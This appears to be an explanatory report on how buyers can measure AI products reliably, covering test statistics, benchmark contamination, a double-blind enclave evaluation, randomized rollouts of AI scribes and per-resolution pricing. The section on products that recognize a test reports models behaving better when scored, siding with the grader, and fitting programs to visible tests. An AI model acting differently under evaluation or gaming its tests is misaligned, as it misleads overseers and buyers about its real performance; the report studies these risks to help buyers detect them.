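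Repeating the same tasks reduces the margin of error less than adding new ones. Suppose half the variation in results comes from differences in task difficulty and half from the product's inconsistency. Running each of 200 tasks five times then cuts the margin from 6.9 points to 5.4. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would cut it to 3.1, but somebody would have to write 800 more reference answers. Repeated runs also show whether the product fails on the same claims in every run or on a different fifth of them each time, which the average score doesn't show.

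Choosing the product with the highest score adds another error, because luck has probably inflated that score. Suppose five products each have a true success rate of 50% and are tested on 200 tasks, which gives each score a standard error of 3.5 points. On average, the highest of the five scores will be 1.16 standard errors above the true rate, so the winner will look about 4 points better than it is.

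| Tasks | Margin of error | Inflation, best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 800 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

These figures, all in points, apply to equally good products whose errors are independent. Products tested on the same tasks usually do poorly on the same ones, which reduces the inflation. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best score of five is inflated by 2.9 points instead of 4.1. The inflation is also smaller when one product is clearly better, because it needs less luck to win.

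Vendors can also get inflated scores by testing many variants and picking the best. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a round-up of recent work on AI policy, Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Arena before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the top scorer would look about two standard errors better than it is, or about 7 percentage points on a 200-task suite.

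In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this inflation in a setting close to a buyer's trial. They had software search for the best instructions for 11 models on math and law questions, then compared the best score with a reference value computed from many random splits of the questions. The best score was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the search method. For the model Yi-1.5, one search lowered accuracy on math from 19.6% to 19.3%, but the best score it produced was 21.4%, so a buyer would have deployed the new instructions believing they helped.

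In 109 of 176 such cases, the best score correctly indicated whether tuning had helped. Zhang and colleagues' method repeatedly uses some questions to choose among candidates and others to score the choice. It was right in 167 cases, although the comparison favors it because the reference value follows the same selection rule.

A buyer can get most of the benefit by choosing the winner on one set of tasks and scoring it again on another. The second score will usually be a few points lower. A buyer who skips the second test and sees 54% in testing become 50% in production may blame the rollout, even though the drop only reflects a lucky test score.

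### How reuse wears a suite out

Every time a team changes a product after seeing its score, some information about the test gets into the product. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large this effect can be, using data that contained nothing to learn. They generated examples with 10,000 random features each, labeled them at random, and split them evenly between a training set and a holdout, the data set aside for a final test.

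Their program kept the 500 features that best seemed to predict the label in the training set and were also correlated with it in the same direction in the holdout. It then scored over 63% accuracy on that same holdout, although no method could beat 50% on new data.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, and the analyst can query the holdout only through it. If the training and holdout scores are within a set distance (4 points in the experiment), it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they are further apart, it returns the holdout score with a little random noise and counts that answer against a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, it stops answering. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

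A buyer can apply the principle without the software. The colleague who keeps the decision set tells the trial team only whether its tuning score holds up, and does so just a few times.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a similar rule for online contests such as those on Kaggle, where teams submit predictions and are ranked on a leaderboard. The rule shows a team a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so teams don't see small, lucky gains.

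Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored at least 50%, and takes a majority vote of them on each question. The attacker's score climbs steadily on an ordinary leaderboard but barely moves under the Ladder, and the final answers are no better than guesses on new questions.

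Small suites are much more exposed to this. Fifty rounds of random answers would produce a sheet that scores about 52.5% on a suite of 4,000 questions, the number in Blum and Hardt's experiment, and about 61% on a suite of 200.

Real contestants seem to do less than such an attacker could. When Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle photo contest with 1,785 submissions, they found little overfitting, which is tuning to one test's quirks in ways that fail on new data. The Ladder's rankings were almost identical to Kaggle's.

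The latest evidence on tuning on the test also tends to be reassuring. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and text models in 1,200 searches for the best training settings. In each search they compared the settings that did best on the test with those that did best on separate data. Choosing on the test inflated scores, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs. On the two image benchmarks, both methods gave the same score in 41% and 48% of searches, nearly always because they had picked the same settings. When every model was tuned the same way, the rankings barely changed.

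But Fregonara and colleagues note that a model tuned on the test has an advantage over one that wasn't. The current product usually has this advantage in a renewal decision, because the buyer's staff have spent a year adjusting its instructions against the suite, while the challenger has never been run on it. Testing both products on a new decision set removes the advantage. The comparison is fairer still if the challenger also gets the tuning set and as many rounds of adjustment as the current product had.

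Automated tuning will probably make private tests unreliable sooner. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that when leading language models search for better programs using a test they can see, they fit the program to that test without being told to cheat. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), Bertran, Roth and Wu gave AI agents access to the test data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the resulting score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data.

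Bertran and colleagues also tried a stricter version of the Ladder, in which agents learned only whether each attempt beat the best so far. Across eight datasets, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores, so a buyer loses little by withholding the scores.

The mathematical guarantee is less useful at a buyer's scale. With 5,000 test examples, up to 50 attempts and seven improvements, it puts the reported score within 2.4 to 4.7 points of the true score, and the limit is wider for later improvements. With 200 tasks, the same formula gives 12 to 24 points. These are worst-case limits, but they mean that a small suite can't rely on the method alone and needs new tasks regularly. The buyer can take these from its daily work and move tasks that have already influenced a decision to the tuning set.

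### When the vendor can read the test

Most buyers reach a model through its vendor's servers, so the vendor receives every test prompt in plain text. Even if the buyer keeps the reference answers private, anyone with the prompts can usually work them out. If 30 of 200 test tasks leaked into training, and the product now gets all 30 right instead of half, its score rises by 7.5 percentage points even though its work hasn't improved.

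Public benchmarks have had this problem for years. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues as strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into roughly half of the 31 models it tested. MINT Research points out that the study's abstract does not include that fraction. *Double Blind Evals* also cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that contamination raises larger models' scores more.

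Private tasks are less likely than public ones to be in a product's training data at first, and contracts that forbid the vendor to store prompts or train on them help keep it that way. The buyer can't check compliance directly, but it can compare the product's score on old tasks with its score on new ones of the same kind. With 200 of each, the comparison will reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more, and a gap may just mean that the new tasks are harder. But if one product does much better on the old tasks and its rivals don't, that is a good reason to retire them.

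A buyer can test a model without showing the vendor anything by downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and running it on its own machines. Or a third party can run the test. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a program in July that lets organizations submit a private dataset and a task and receive measurements of top models on them. NIST keeps the data in an isolated environment so that nobody trains on it. The first three tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so a typical insurer can't use the program yet.

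### The August 2026 pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and four partners tried to keep test questions private while testing a model whose owner won't release it. Until then, either the evaluator handed over its questions or the developer handed over its model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model contaminated by test questions to a student who has seen the exam. The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company running the machine can't read it.

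The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that Google had released a year earlier. Two evaluators tested it separately. AVERI, a nonprofit auditing institute, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts for eliciting harmful content in Singapore's context. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange.

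| Party | What it brought | What the enclave hid from it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model's weights (its trained parameters) and the code that runs it | The prompts and the model's answers |
| AVERI | MLCommons' reserve prompts | The weights |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Its own prompts | The weights |
| Google Cloud | The computer | Whatever the enclave held in memory |

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

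1. The model's owner gathers the weights and code, the evaluator gathers its prompts and scoring code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other privilege.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The chip signs with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, so an impostor can't produce the signature, and any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
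4. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model or the test to practice on.
5. Each party uploads its confidential material and its code, blacking out the parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. For the blacked-out parts, a program confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
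7. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

According to MINT Research, only AVERI decrypted and graded its results. It gave Google a confidential report, and the partners published no safety score, so the public can't learn from the pilot how safe Gemini is. The pilot does show that the procedure can run on a real commercial model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* contrasts this with a 2024 rehearsal that used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

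The secrecy also depends on more trust than the seven steps suggest. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google couldn't rebuild the model's code from open-source parts in time, so nobody outside could inspect all of it, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint. An enclave protects users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude, and here the cloud company also owned the model being tested. None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but AVERI had to rely partly on assurances from the company it was testing.

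The seven steps also don't show that customers are using the model that was tested. An earlier prototype, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), was designed to give customers proof, with each answer, that it came from the model that passed the audit. It ran a compressed Llama model on ordinary processors, at almost 22 times the cost of running it on a graphics chip. The 2026 pilot avoided most of that overhead by using an NVIDIA chip with its own enclave. Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA's measurements, put the extra computing at under 5%.

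The term "double-blind" is also open to dispute. In medicine, a double-blind trial hides from patients and assessors who received which treatment. The pilot achieved what Trask and colleagues also call mutual secrecy, but AVERI's graders knew they were grading Gemini, so it was not blind in the sense of the previous section. A buyer who hears that a product passed a "double-blind" test should ask whether the graders knew which product they were grading.

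An ordinary buyer can't use this method yet, mainly because the vendor has to load its model into the enclave, and few vendors would do that for a mid-sized customer. Trask and colleagues say the bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, which took the most effort. The pilot also ran on a single graphics chip, and the largest models need many. The realistic option is for an evaluator or industry body to run tests on behalf of many buyers at once.

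### Products that recognize a test

Even a perfect enclave hides the test questions only from the vendor. The model still receives them and may detect that they are a test.

AI companies have reported that models recognize tests more often as they improve. The Information's *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested* says Anthropic found that its Mythos model, then unreleased, mentioned tests more often than its predecessors, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Counting these mentions is only a rough measure of the problem, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave the same way. The article adds that the trend could undermine the test scores AI companies show to potential clients.

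Recognizing a test matters most if the model has also learned to please whoever scores it. In July 2026 the evaluator Apollo Research published experiments on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run, which included no safety training. The researchers trained the versions to believe that the grader wanted one thing and the developer another. MINT Research reports that in one scenario, about breaking a promise, an early version sided with the grader 40% of the time and a later one 87%. This shows that ordinary training can push a model toward siding with the grader. It doesn't show that today's products do the same in a buyer's trial, because the researchers planted those beliefs and o3 is an old model.

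Suppose a claims product skips reading the customer's attachments on 10% of claims. A buyer who checks for this on 200 test claims is practically certain to catch it. But if the product recognizes 95% of the test claims as a test and reads every attachment on those, it will skip the attachments on only about one claim in the 200, and there is a 37% chance that it will skip them on none. A clean result is then only weak evidence that the product reads attachments reliably.

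Even if a product recognizes that it is being tested, a low score is bad news and a high score shows that it can do the work, because recognizing a test doesn't supply missing knowledge. But the product may be less careful when nobody is scoring it.

One remedy is to make test tasks resemble real work. Tidy wording, invented names or 200 requests in one hour from a new account often reveal that a task is a test. The buyer can use real claims with their typos and scanned attachments, and send them through the usual account, mixed in with the day's traffic. It can also score a random sample of live work by the same rules and compare the results. If the product checks attachments on 99% of test claims and 90% of live ones, the test score overstates its performance on live work.

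A buyer can also run the product alongside staff, often called shadow mode, by giving it every claim the staff receive and recording its answers without acting on them. An insurer with 1,000 claims a week would have 4,000 after a month, enough to bring the margin of error down to about 1.5 points. The claims are real work for customers and staff, so nothing marks them as a test.

The staff's decisions then serve as the answer key, but some of them are wrong. An experienced adjuster can recheck a sample of the claims on which the product and the staff disagree, without knowing which answer came from the product. The adjuster can also recheck a smaller sample of the claims on which they agree, to find errors both made.

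Shadow mode works better for products that give answers than for products that take actions. If the product would normally send a letter or move money, the buyer has to block the action and return a fake confirmation, which gives the product another clue that the situation isn't real. The vendor also sees live customer data, which may require permission. And since nobody acts on the answers, a month of shadow running can't show whether staff would catch the product's mistakes or copy them.

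## What do randomized rollouts and measured outcomes reveal?

To find out whether staff catch a product's mistakes or copy them, the buyer has to let staff use it and compare their results with those of similar staff who don't have it. The most reliable way to do this is a randomized rollout, which gives the product first to staff chosen at random. Many buyers already introduce new software in stages, so the main extra work is drawing names at random and keeping records.

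### How the design works

Suppose the insurer wants to know how product B affects its claims work. It gives the product to a randomly chosen half of its claims handlers, while the other half, the control group, works as before. Random selection makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Volunteers would differ from the rest, because people who ask for a new tool are often keener or more overloaded. Both groups work through the same weeks, so a quiet December affects them equally.

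Before the rollout, the insurer writes down one main outcome, such as the share of settlements that someone later has to correct. If it looked at 20 outcomes afterwards, about one would seem significant by chance even if the product did nothing. It takes the outcome from records of corrections, complaints or time stamps rather than asking the handlers, because the product's explanations could sway their opinions.

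The insurer then analyzes all the handlers in their randomly assigned groups, whether or not they used the product. Statisticians call this "intention to treat." Dropping the handlers who gave up on the product would leave only those it suited. Similarly, if the insurer randomizes claims instead of handlers, and the product settles 70 claims in every 100 and passes the hardest 30 to staff, the insurer has to count all 100, because almost any product looks good on the easiest 70.

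This rule gives a smaller number than the effect on users. If people who ignore the product are unaffected by it,

average effect on everyone assigned = share who use it × effect on those who use it

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-month trial that gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, to a random half of 7,137 office workers. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, which covers the 2026 update, reports that 80% of those offered the tool used it, and that these users spent about two fewer hours a week on email. The average saving across everyone offered the tool was 1.4 hours a week, which is the more relevant figure for a buyer who pays for a license for everyone.

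### A hospital system tests two rival products

UCLA Health, a hospital system in Los Angeles, used a randomized rollout to help choose between two AI scribes, which record a patient's visit and draft the note for the doctor to edit. The registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*, states that UCLA would select one tool for the whole system based on the result. UCLA randomized the rollout so that other trends and the December holidays would not blur the effect.

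*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that UCLA ran from November 2024 to January 2025. UCLA randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or no scribe, constraining the draw so that the groups began with similar writing times, burnout scores and clinic days. The main outcome was the time the records system logged for writing each note. According to the trial-tracking site Syfrah (2025), UCLA compared each physician's second month in the trial with the six months before it.

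The table compares each scribe with the control group, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The last three rows come from surveys.

| Outcome | Nabla | DAX |
|---|---|---|
| Logged writing time per note | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) |
| Working conditions and burnout (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.69 (1.14 to 4.23) | +2.83 (1.28 to 4.37) |
| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) |
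| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |

In the surveys, physicians with either scribe reported less strain than those without one. DAX did slightly better than Nabla on all three measures, but the differences were much smaller than the uncertainty. The logs show a clear time saving only for Nabla. A buyer who had only the surveys would have judged the two products equal or leaned toward DAX.

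The surveys measured strain and the logs measured speed, so both results can be right. Nabla's lead is also uncertain, because the interval for DAX includes time savings almost as large as Nabla's. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compares the two directly and finds Nabla 7.8% faster, but the interval barely excludes zero.

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians using Nabla cut their writing time by 41 seconds a note, from 4:30 to 3:49. The control group, which had no new product, also got 18 seconds faster, leaving a difference of 23 seconds. Without a control group, UCLA would have credited Nabla with nearly twice that saving. For a doctor who writes 35 notes a week, roughly the average in the Nabla group, 23 seconds a note comes to about 13 minutes.

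Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where it was used, it saved almost 80 seconds on each. UCLA might not save as much time on each additional visit if it pushed for wider use, since doctors probably chose the visits where a scribe helps most.

The trial has two weaknesses. First, UCLA submitted its registry entry five weeks after the start, so outsiders can't confirm that it had chosen the main outcome in advance, although the month that outcome covers had only just begun. Second, UCLA measured speed from records but relied on the opinions of the physicians using the product to judge accuracy. They reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors, most often omissions and wrong pronouns, but they couldn't report errors they had overlooked. A faster note may not be an improvement if it contains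 more mistakes.

### When staff choose for themselves

Most evaluations of AI scribes aren't randomized. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, for example, surveyed volunteers at six health systems before and after 30 days of use.

A much stronger non-randomized study, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* compared 1,809 clinicians who got a scribe at five academic health systems with 6,772 colleagues who did not. Clinicians opted in at four of the five systems. To allow for that, the researchers used "difference-in-differences," which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among the adopters.

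Adopters spent 0.11 fewer hours on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patients than before, while the others spent 0.11 hours more. The difference is 0.22 hours (13 minutes), or 16 minutes after adjustment for the clinician, the month and the number of visits. Comparing adopters' time before and after would have shown less than half the adjusted benefit here, whereas at UCLA it would have shown nearly double the benefit. Without a comparison group, a buyer can't tell whether the benefit is overstated or understated.

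The study also found 0.49 more visits a week among adopters, worth about $167 a month in billing per clinician. Visits fell in both groups, but by less among adopters. Time spent on records outside working hours did not change significantly. The third of adopters who used a scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes, but they chose to use it that much, so part of the saving may reflect who they are rather than the scribe's effect.

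Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without the product. Trends before adoption were mostly similar, which supports the assumption, but the method can't rule out that clinicians signed up just as their workload was about to change.

A buyer who wants everyone to have the product eventually can instead randomize when each person gets it. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial of Abridge, another scribe, at UW Health in Wisconsin. Researchers assigned 66 clinicians to three waves that started six weeks apart, and those still waiting served as the control group. Because the trial measured each clinician both without and with the product, it needed far fewer people than a trial with separate groups.

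Clinicians with an AI scribe spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Their scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Work outside office hours also seemed to fall by half an hour a day. But when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations, which they traced to the way the software scales time to an eight-hour day, the drop shrank to 0.19 hours and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers should set the rules for cleaning records before they see the results.

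### Asking people how much time they saved

Surveys can be accurate on average but a poor guide to individual results. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compared the survey answers of 252 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, with their logs. Of the physicians, 86.5% said the scribe had cut their documentation time, and average time did fall, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour. But a physician's answer had no detectable link to their own logs. The estimated chance of answering "significantly decreases time" was 31% for a physician who had saved nothing and 42.5% for one who had saved 20 minutes an hour.

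This doesn't prove that the physicians were guessing, because noise in the individual logs would hide a weak link. Still, UCSF couldn't have used their answers to decide who should keep a license. The logs were more useful for that because they showed that the slowest writers gained the most.

Opinions and logs sometimes agree. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at Duke University in which 160 clinicians used two scribes one after the other, half of them in each order. This crossover design compares the products within the same person, so differences between people cancel out. Clinicians were more satisfied with one scribe, by 0.60 points on a seven-point scale, and it also saved them about three more minutes a day. Neither scribe reduced evening work much. A satisfaction survey would have picked the right product, but the buyer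 would have needed the logs to know that.

The research group METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI coding tools, while believing the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR could not produce a reliable estimate in its 2026 follow-up because many programmers avoided doing tasks without AI.

Another problem is that time saved with office assistants may not turn into more work. *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* (Werner, 2025) says that 20,000 British civil servants tried the assistant in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is a little over two hours a week, which is not hugely different from the logged email savings in the experiment by Dillon and colleagues, although the two cover different work. But Collab365 reports that that experiment found no clear change in how many tasks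 people completed.

In the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff kept a diary of each task. The evaluators counted a task as lost time if the user threw the output away or did the task only because Copilot was there. By that measure, savings were small on most tasks, and scheduling and image generation took longer. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that staff made slides over seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed corrections. The department found no evidence of higher productivity, although 72% of respondents were satisfied.

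The department may have missed a chance to run a randomized rollout at little extra cost. It gave about 700 of its 1,000 licenses to volunteers and the other 300 to randomly selected staff, so it could have compared work records for those 300 with records for a random sample of staff without a license. Instead it interviewed six colleagues without licenses, and only 32% of license holders filled in the diary.

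### Why good measurements are hard to get

Small effects need large groups. By the same conventions as for blind comparisons, detecting a difference of *δ* takes about this many people per group:

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*² ≈ 15.7 × *σ*² / *δ*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome across people. UCLA's confidence intervals imply that *σ* was about 25 percentage points for the change in writing time. Detecting a 10% saving would then take about 100 physicians per group, a 5% saving about 390, and a 3% saving about 1,090. UCLA had about 79 per group, slightly too few to reliably detect even the 9.5% saving it found. A trial that small tends to reach significance only when chance inflates the measured effect, so Nabla's true saving may be smaller.

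Measuring rare outcomes takes even more data. If the insurer wants to know whether a product cuts complaints from 5% of claims to 4%, it needs about 6,700 claims in each group. At 1,000 claims a week, it would have to include every claim for about three months, then wait for customers to complain. Complaints also miss most overpayments, because few customers report them. The insurer would have to audit a random sample of settlements to find those.

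Some outcomes take months to collect. UCLA also planned to check whether patients noticed a difference, and the protocol for its *AI Scribe Patient Experience Study* (2025) allows patients up to six months after a visit to return a survey. The protocol is dated 11 months after the trial ended. Patients returned only 749 surveys from 36,235 eligible visits, about 2%.

People in the control group may also benefit from the product. A handler with product B might pass on a useful template or use the product on a colleague's difficult claim. That makes the two groups more alike, so the product looks less useful than it is. The insurer can reduce this by randomizing whole teams or offices, but this takes more people because colleagues resemble one another. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a team and *ρ* is the share of the variation that lies between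 teams. With teams of ten and *ρ* = 0.05, the insurer needs 45% more handlers.

The product can also change during the trial. Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor controls the scribe and need not announce updates, so the tool in week 15 may not be the one from week 2. Their team looked for sudden shifts by running a difference-in-differences test on usage and time data over rolling two-week windows, and found none during the trial. Results can also become outdated after a trial ends. UCLA's physicians finished their trial in January 2025 and the paper came out that November, so the vendors had ten months to change both products before publication.

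Logs have flaws too. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* acknowledges that its records couldn't distinguish a doctor working in a patient's file from a file left open while the doctor talked to the patient. If this happens equally in both groups, it mostly adds noise. But a scribe may change how long doctors leave the file open, which would bias the comparison.

The worst outcomes to measure are those the product can influence directly, such as satisfaction scores from customers who chatted with it. The insurer would do better to count repeat contacts or reopened claims. Patients' ratings of their doctor are harder to sway, because the patients aren't rating the scribe.

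Billing data can also be affected when the product writes the notes behind the bill. UCSF reported that AI scribes were associated with higher physician revenue, but it is unclear whether doctors were providing more care or just coding it differently. The different coding may also be an improvement. In the Wisconsin trial, professional coders scored AI-drafted notes 6.87 out of 10 for how well they matched the billed diagnoses, against 5.94 for notes written by people. A buyer should determine whether it is measuring more care, different coding or better coding, especially if the contract ties payment to the result.

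### If staff feel better, does the clock matter?

A hospital could reply that it bought scribes to reduce its doctors' exhaustion, not to save time. Only the doctors can report whether they are less exhausted, and the evidence that scribes help is fairly good. Two randomized trials found less exhaustion among doctors who used a scribe, though the result for Nabla at UCLA fell just short of statistical significance. In the Wisconsin trial the benefit held steady throughout, whereas a novelty effect would probably have faded.

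AI scribes may also relieve clinicians in ways that logs don't record. The JAMA study's senior author said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time saved was unlikely to account fully for the drop in burnout seen in earlier studies. The study's lead author told TechTarget, in *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience*, that she loves being able to look at her patients without worrying about missing a detail.

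But these doctors knew whether they had a scribe, even though UCLA didn't tell them which of the two they had, according to Syfrah. Doctors who got one may have answered generously, and doctors left waiting may have been annoyed. At UCLA both scribes improved the survey scores by similar amounts, although only one clearly saved time. Doctors may have felt real relief at not having to remember every visit, or they may have welcomed any new help, and the surveys can't separate these explanations. Records of resignations, sick leave and cuts in working hours could, but such effects would take a year or more to show up.

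The objection is right about what counts as a benefit, and the exhaustion scores should count in the decision. They don't show that the notes are accurate or that one scribe is better than the other, and a buyer shouldn't convert them into hours and multiply by a salary. UW Health had a recorded figure for its financial case. After the wider rollout, the number of its clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and the cost of those scribes fell by $4.4 million.

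## Does paying only for results protect the buyer?

A buyer that measures outcomes can also pay by them. Under outcome-based pricing, the vendor is paid only for results, at a price per result set in the contract, whereas a vendor that charges per user or per use gets paid whether or not the work is any good. This pricing is most established in customer service, where companies sell AI agents that answer customers by chat, email or phone. Many of these companies charge per "resolution", meaning a customer's problem that the agent solved without help from staff.

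Intercom began charging per resolution for its AI agent, Fin, in 2023. Its head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, explains why in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. If Fin let a client cut its service staff from 1,000 to 200, Intercom would earn less from per-user fees as the product improved. Clients were also reluctant to pay for every conversation with something that might not work. Charging per resolution moved much of that risk to Intercom, and O'Reilly says the whole company now concentrates on raising the resolution rate.

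This pricing also weakens the vendor's motive to impress the buyer. A vendor paid per user needs the buyer's staff to like the product, while a vendor paid per resolution earns nothing extra when the product flatters a manager, though it still has to win and keep the contract. How well this protects the buyer depends on how resolutions are defined and who counts them.

### What vendors count as resolved

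Customers rarely say that their problem is solved, so vendors have to decide whether silence means it is. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out Intercom's rules, and Zendesk, a rival, publishes its own. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives Salesforce's formal definition, which Martin got from Prasad Raje, a senior vice president there.

| Agent | When a silent customer counts as resolved | List price |
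|---|---|---|
| Fin | The customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help | $0.99 |
| Zendesk | 72 hours pass without follow-up, then a language model reads the conversation and judges the request satisfied | About $1.50 prepaid, $2 otherwise |
| Salesforce Help Agent | At least two turns of messages, no negative feedback, no request for a person, and the session times out (two hours for chat, ten minutes for voice) | $2 |

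The wait for Fin is 24 hours (Mitchell, 2026, *Outcome-Based Pricing Models*). Sher confirms that Intercom charges for a frustrated customer who simply leaves. Some buyers set Fin to collect details before it passes a customer to staff, and Intercom also charges if a customer asks for a person but leaves without giving those details. It doesn't charge when Fin's last message was a question, or when Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to staff.

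When Salesforce announced its pricing, it promised not to charge if the customer "walks away unhappy." Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, and Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why a customer leaves. An unhappy customer who says nothing can therefore still cost the buyer $2. Mitchell's comparison of vendors lists Salesforce as charging only when the customer confirms the resolution. That doesn't match Raje's answer, so buyers have good reason to read the vendor's formal rule instead of a summary.

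Zendesk's rule is the strictest of the three, and its model should catch answers that plainly missed the question. But the model judges only the text of the conversation, which includes the product's own answers. A wrong answer that the customer accepted can look just like a right one. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* argues that neither silence nor an automated check can distinguish a satisfied customer from one who gave up. Zendesk also runs the check that determines how much it earns.

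The resolution rate on a dashboard may not match the bill either. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the reported rate has included "contained" conversations since May 2026. These are conversations that ended quietly but didn't pass the model's check. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 conversations pass the check and another 170 are contained. The old formula gives a rate of 50% and the new one gives 67%. Zendesk charges only for the 500, so the bill is the more cautious measure in this case.

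### From resolutions to outcomes

A vendor can also widen what it charges for. On March 12, 2026, Intercom changed Fin's billing unit from "resolutions" to "outcomes." Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes* says an outcome can now be a handoff to a person if the buyer designed the procedure to end that way. That handoff costs $0.99, the same as a resolution. Handoffs remain free when Fin can't answer or the customer asks for a person.

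Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) gives a fair reason to charge for some cases that Fin, its AI agent, hands to a person. In a disputed payment, for example, Fin may gather the facts and update the records, but the buyer's policy may still require a person to approve the result. The buyer decides whether to set up such handoffs. If it does, it pays for some cases that its own staff must finish, so it is no longer paying only for solved problems.

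The incentive is stronger in sales. Intercom charges $9.99 for each prospect that Fin classifies as meeting the buyer's criteria and $0.99 for each that it classifies as not meeting them. The buyer writes the criteria, but Fin applies them, so Intercom's own product determines which price the buyer pays.

Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin in September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*), so two of the three definitions in the table now belong to one company.

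### What the bill doesn't show

Intercom puts Fin's average resolution rate at 67%. At that rate, a buyer with 1,000 conversations pays for 670 resolutions at $0.99 each, or $663. Suppose 100 of those customers simply gave up. Then Fin solved 570 problems, and each one cost $1.16. In general,

price per real resolution = listed price / (1 − *g*)

where *g* is the share of billed customers who gave up, here 100 out of 670. The bill lists 670 resolutions either way.

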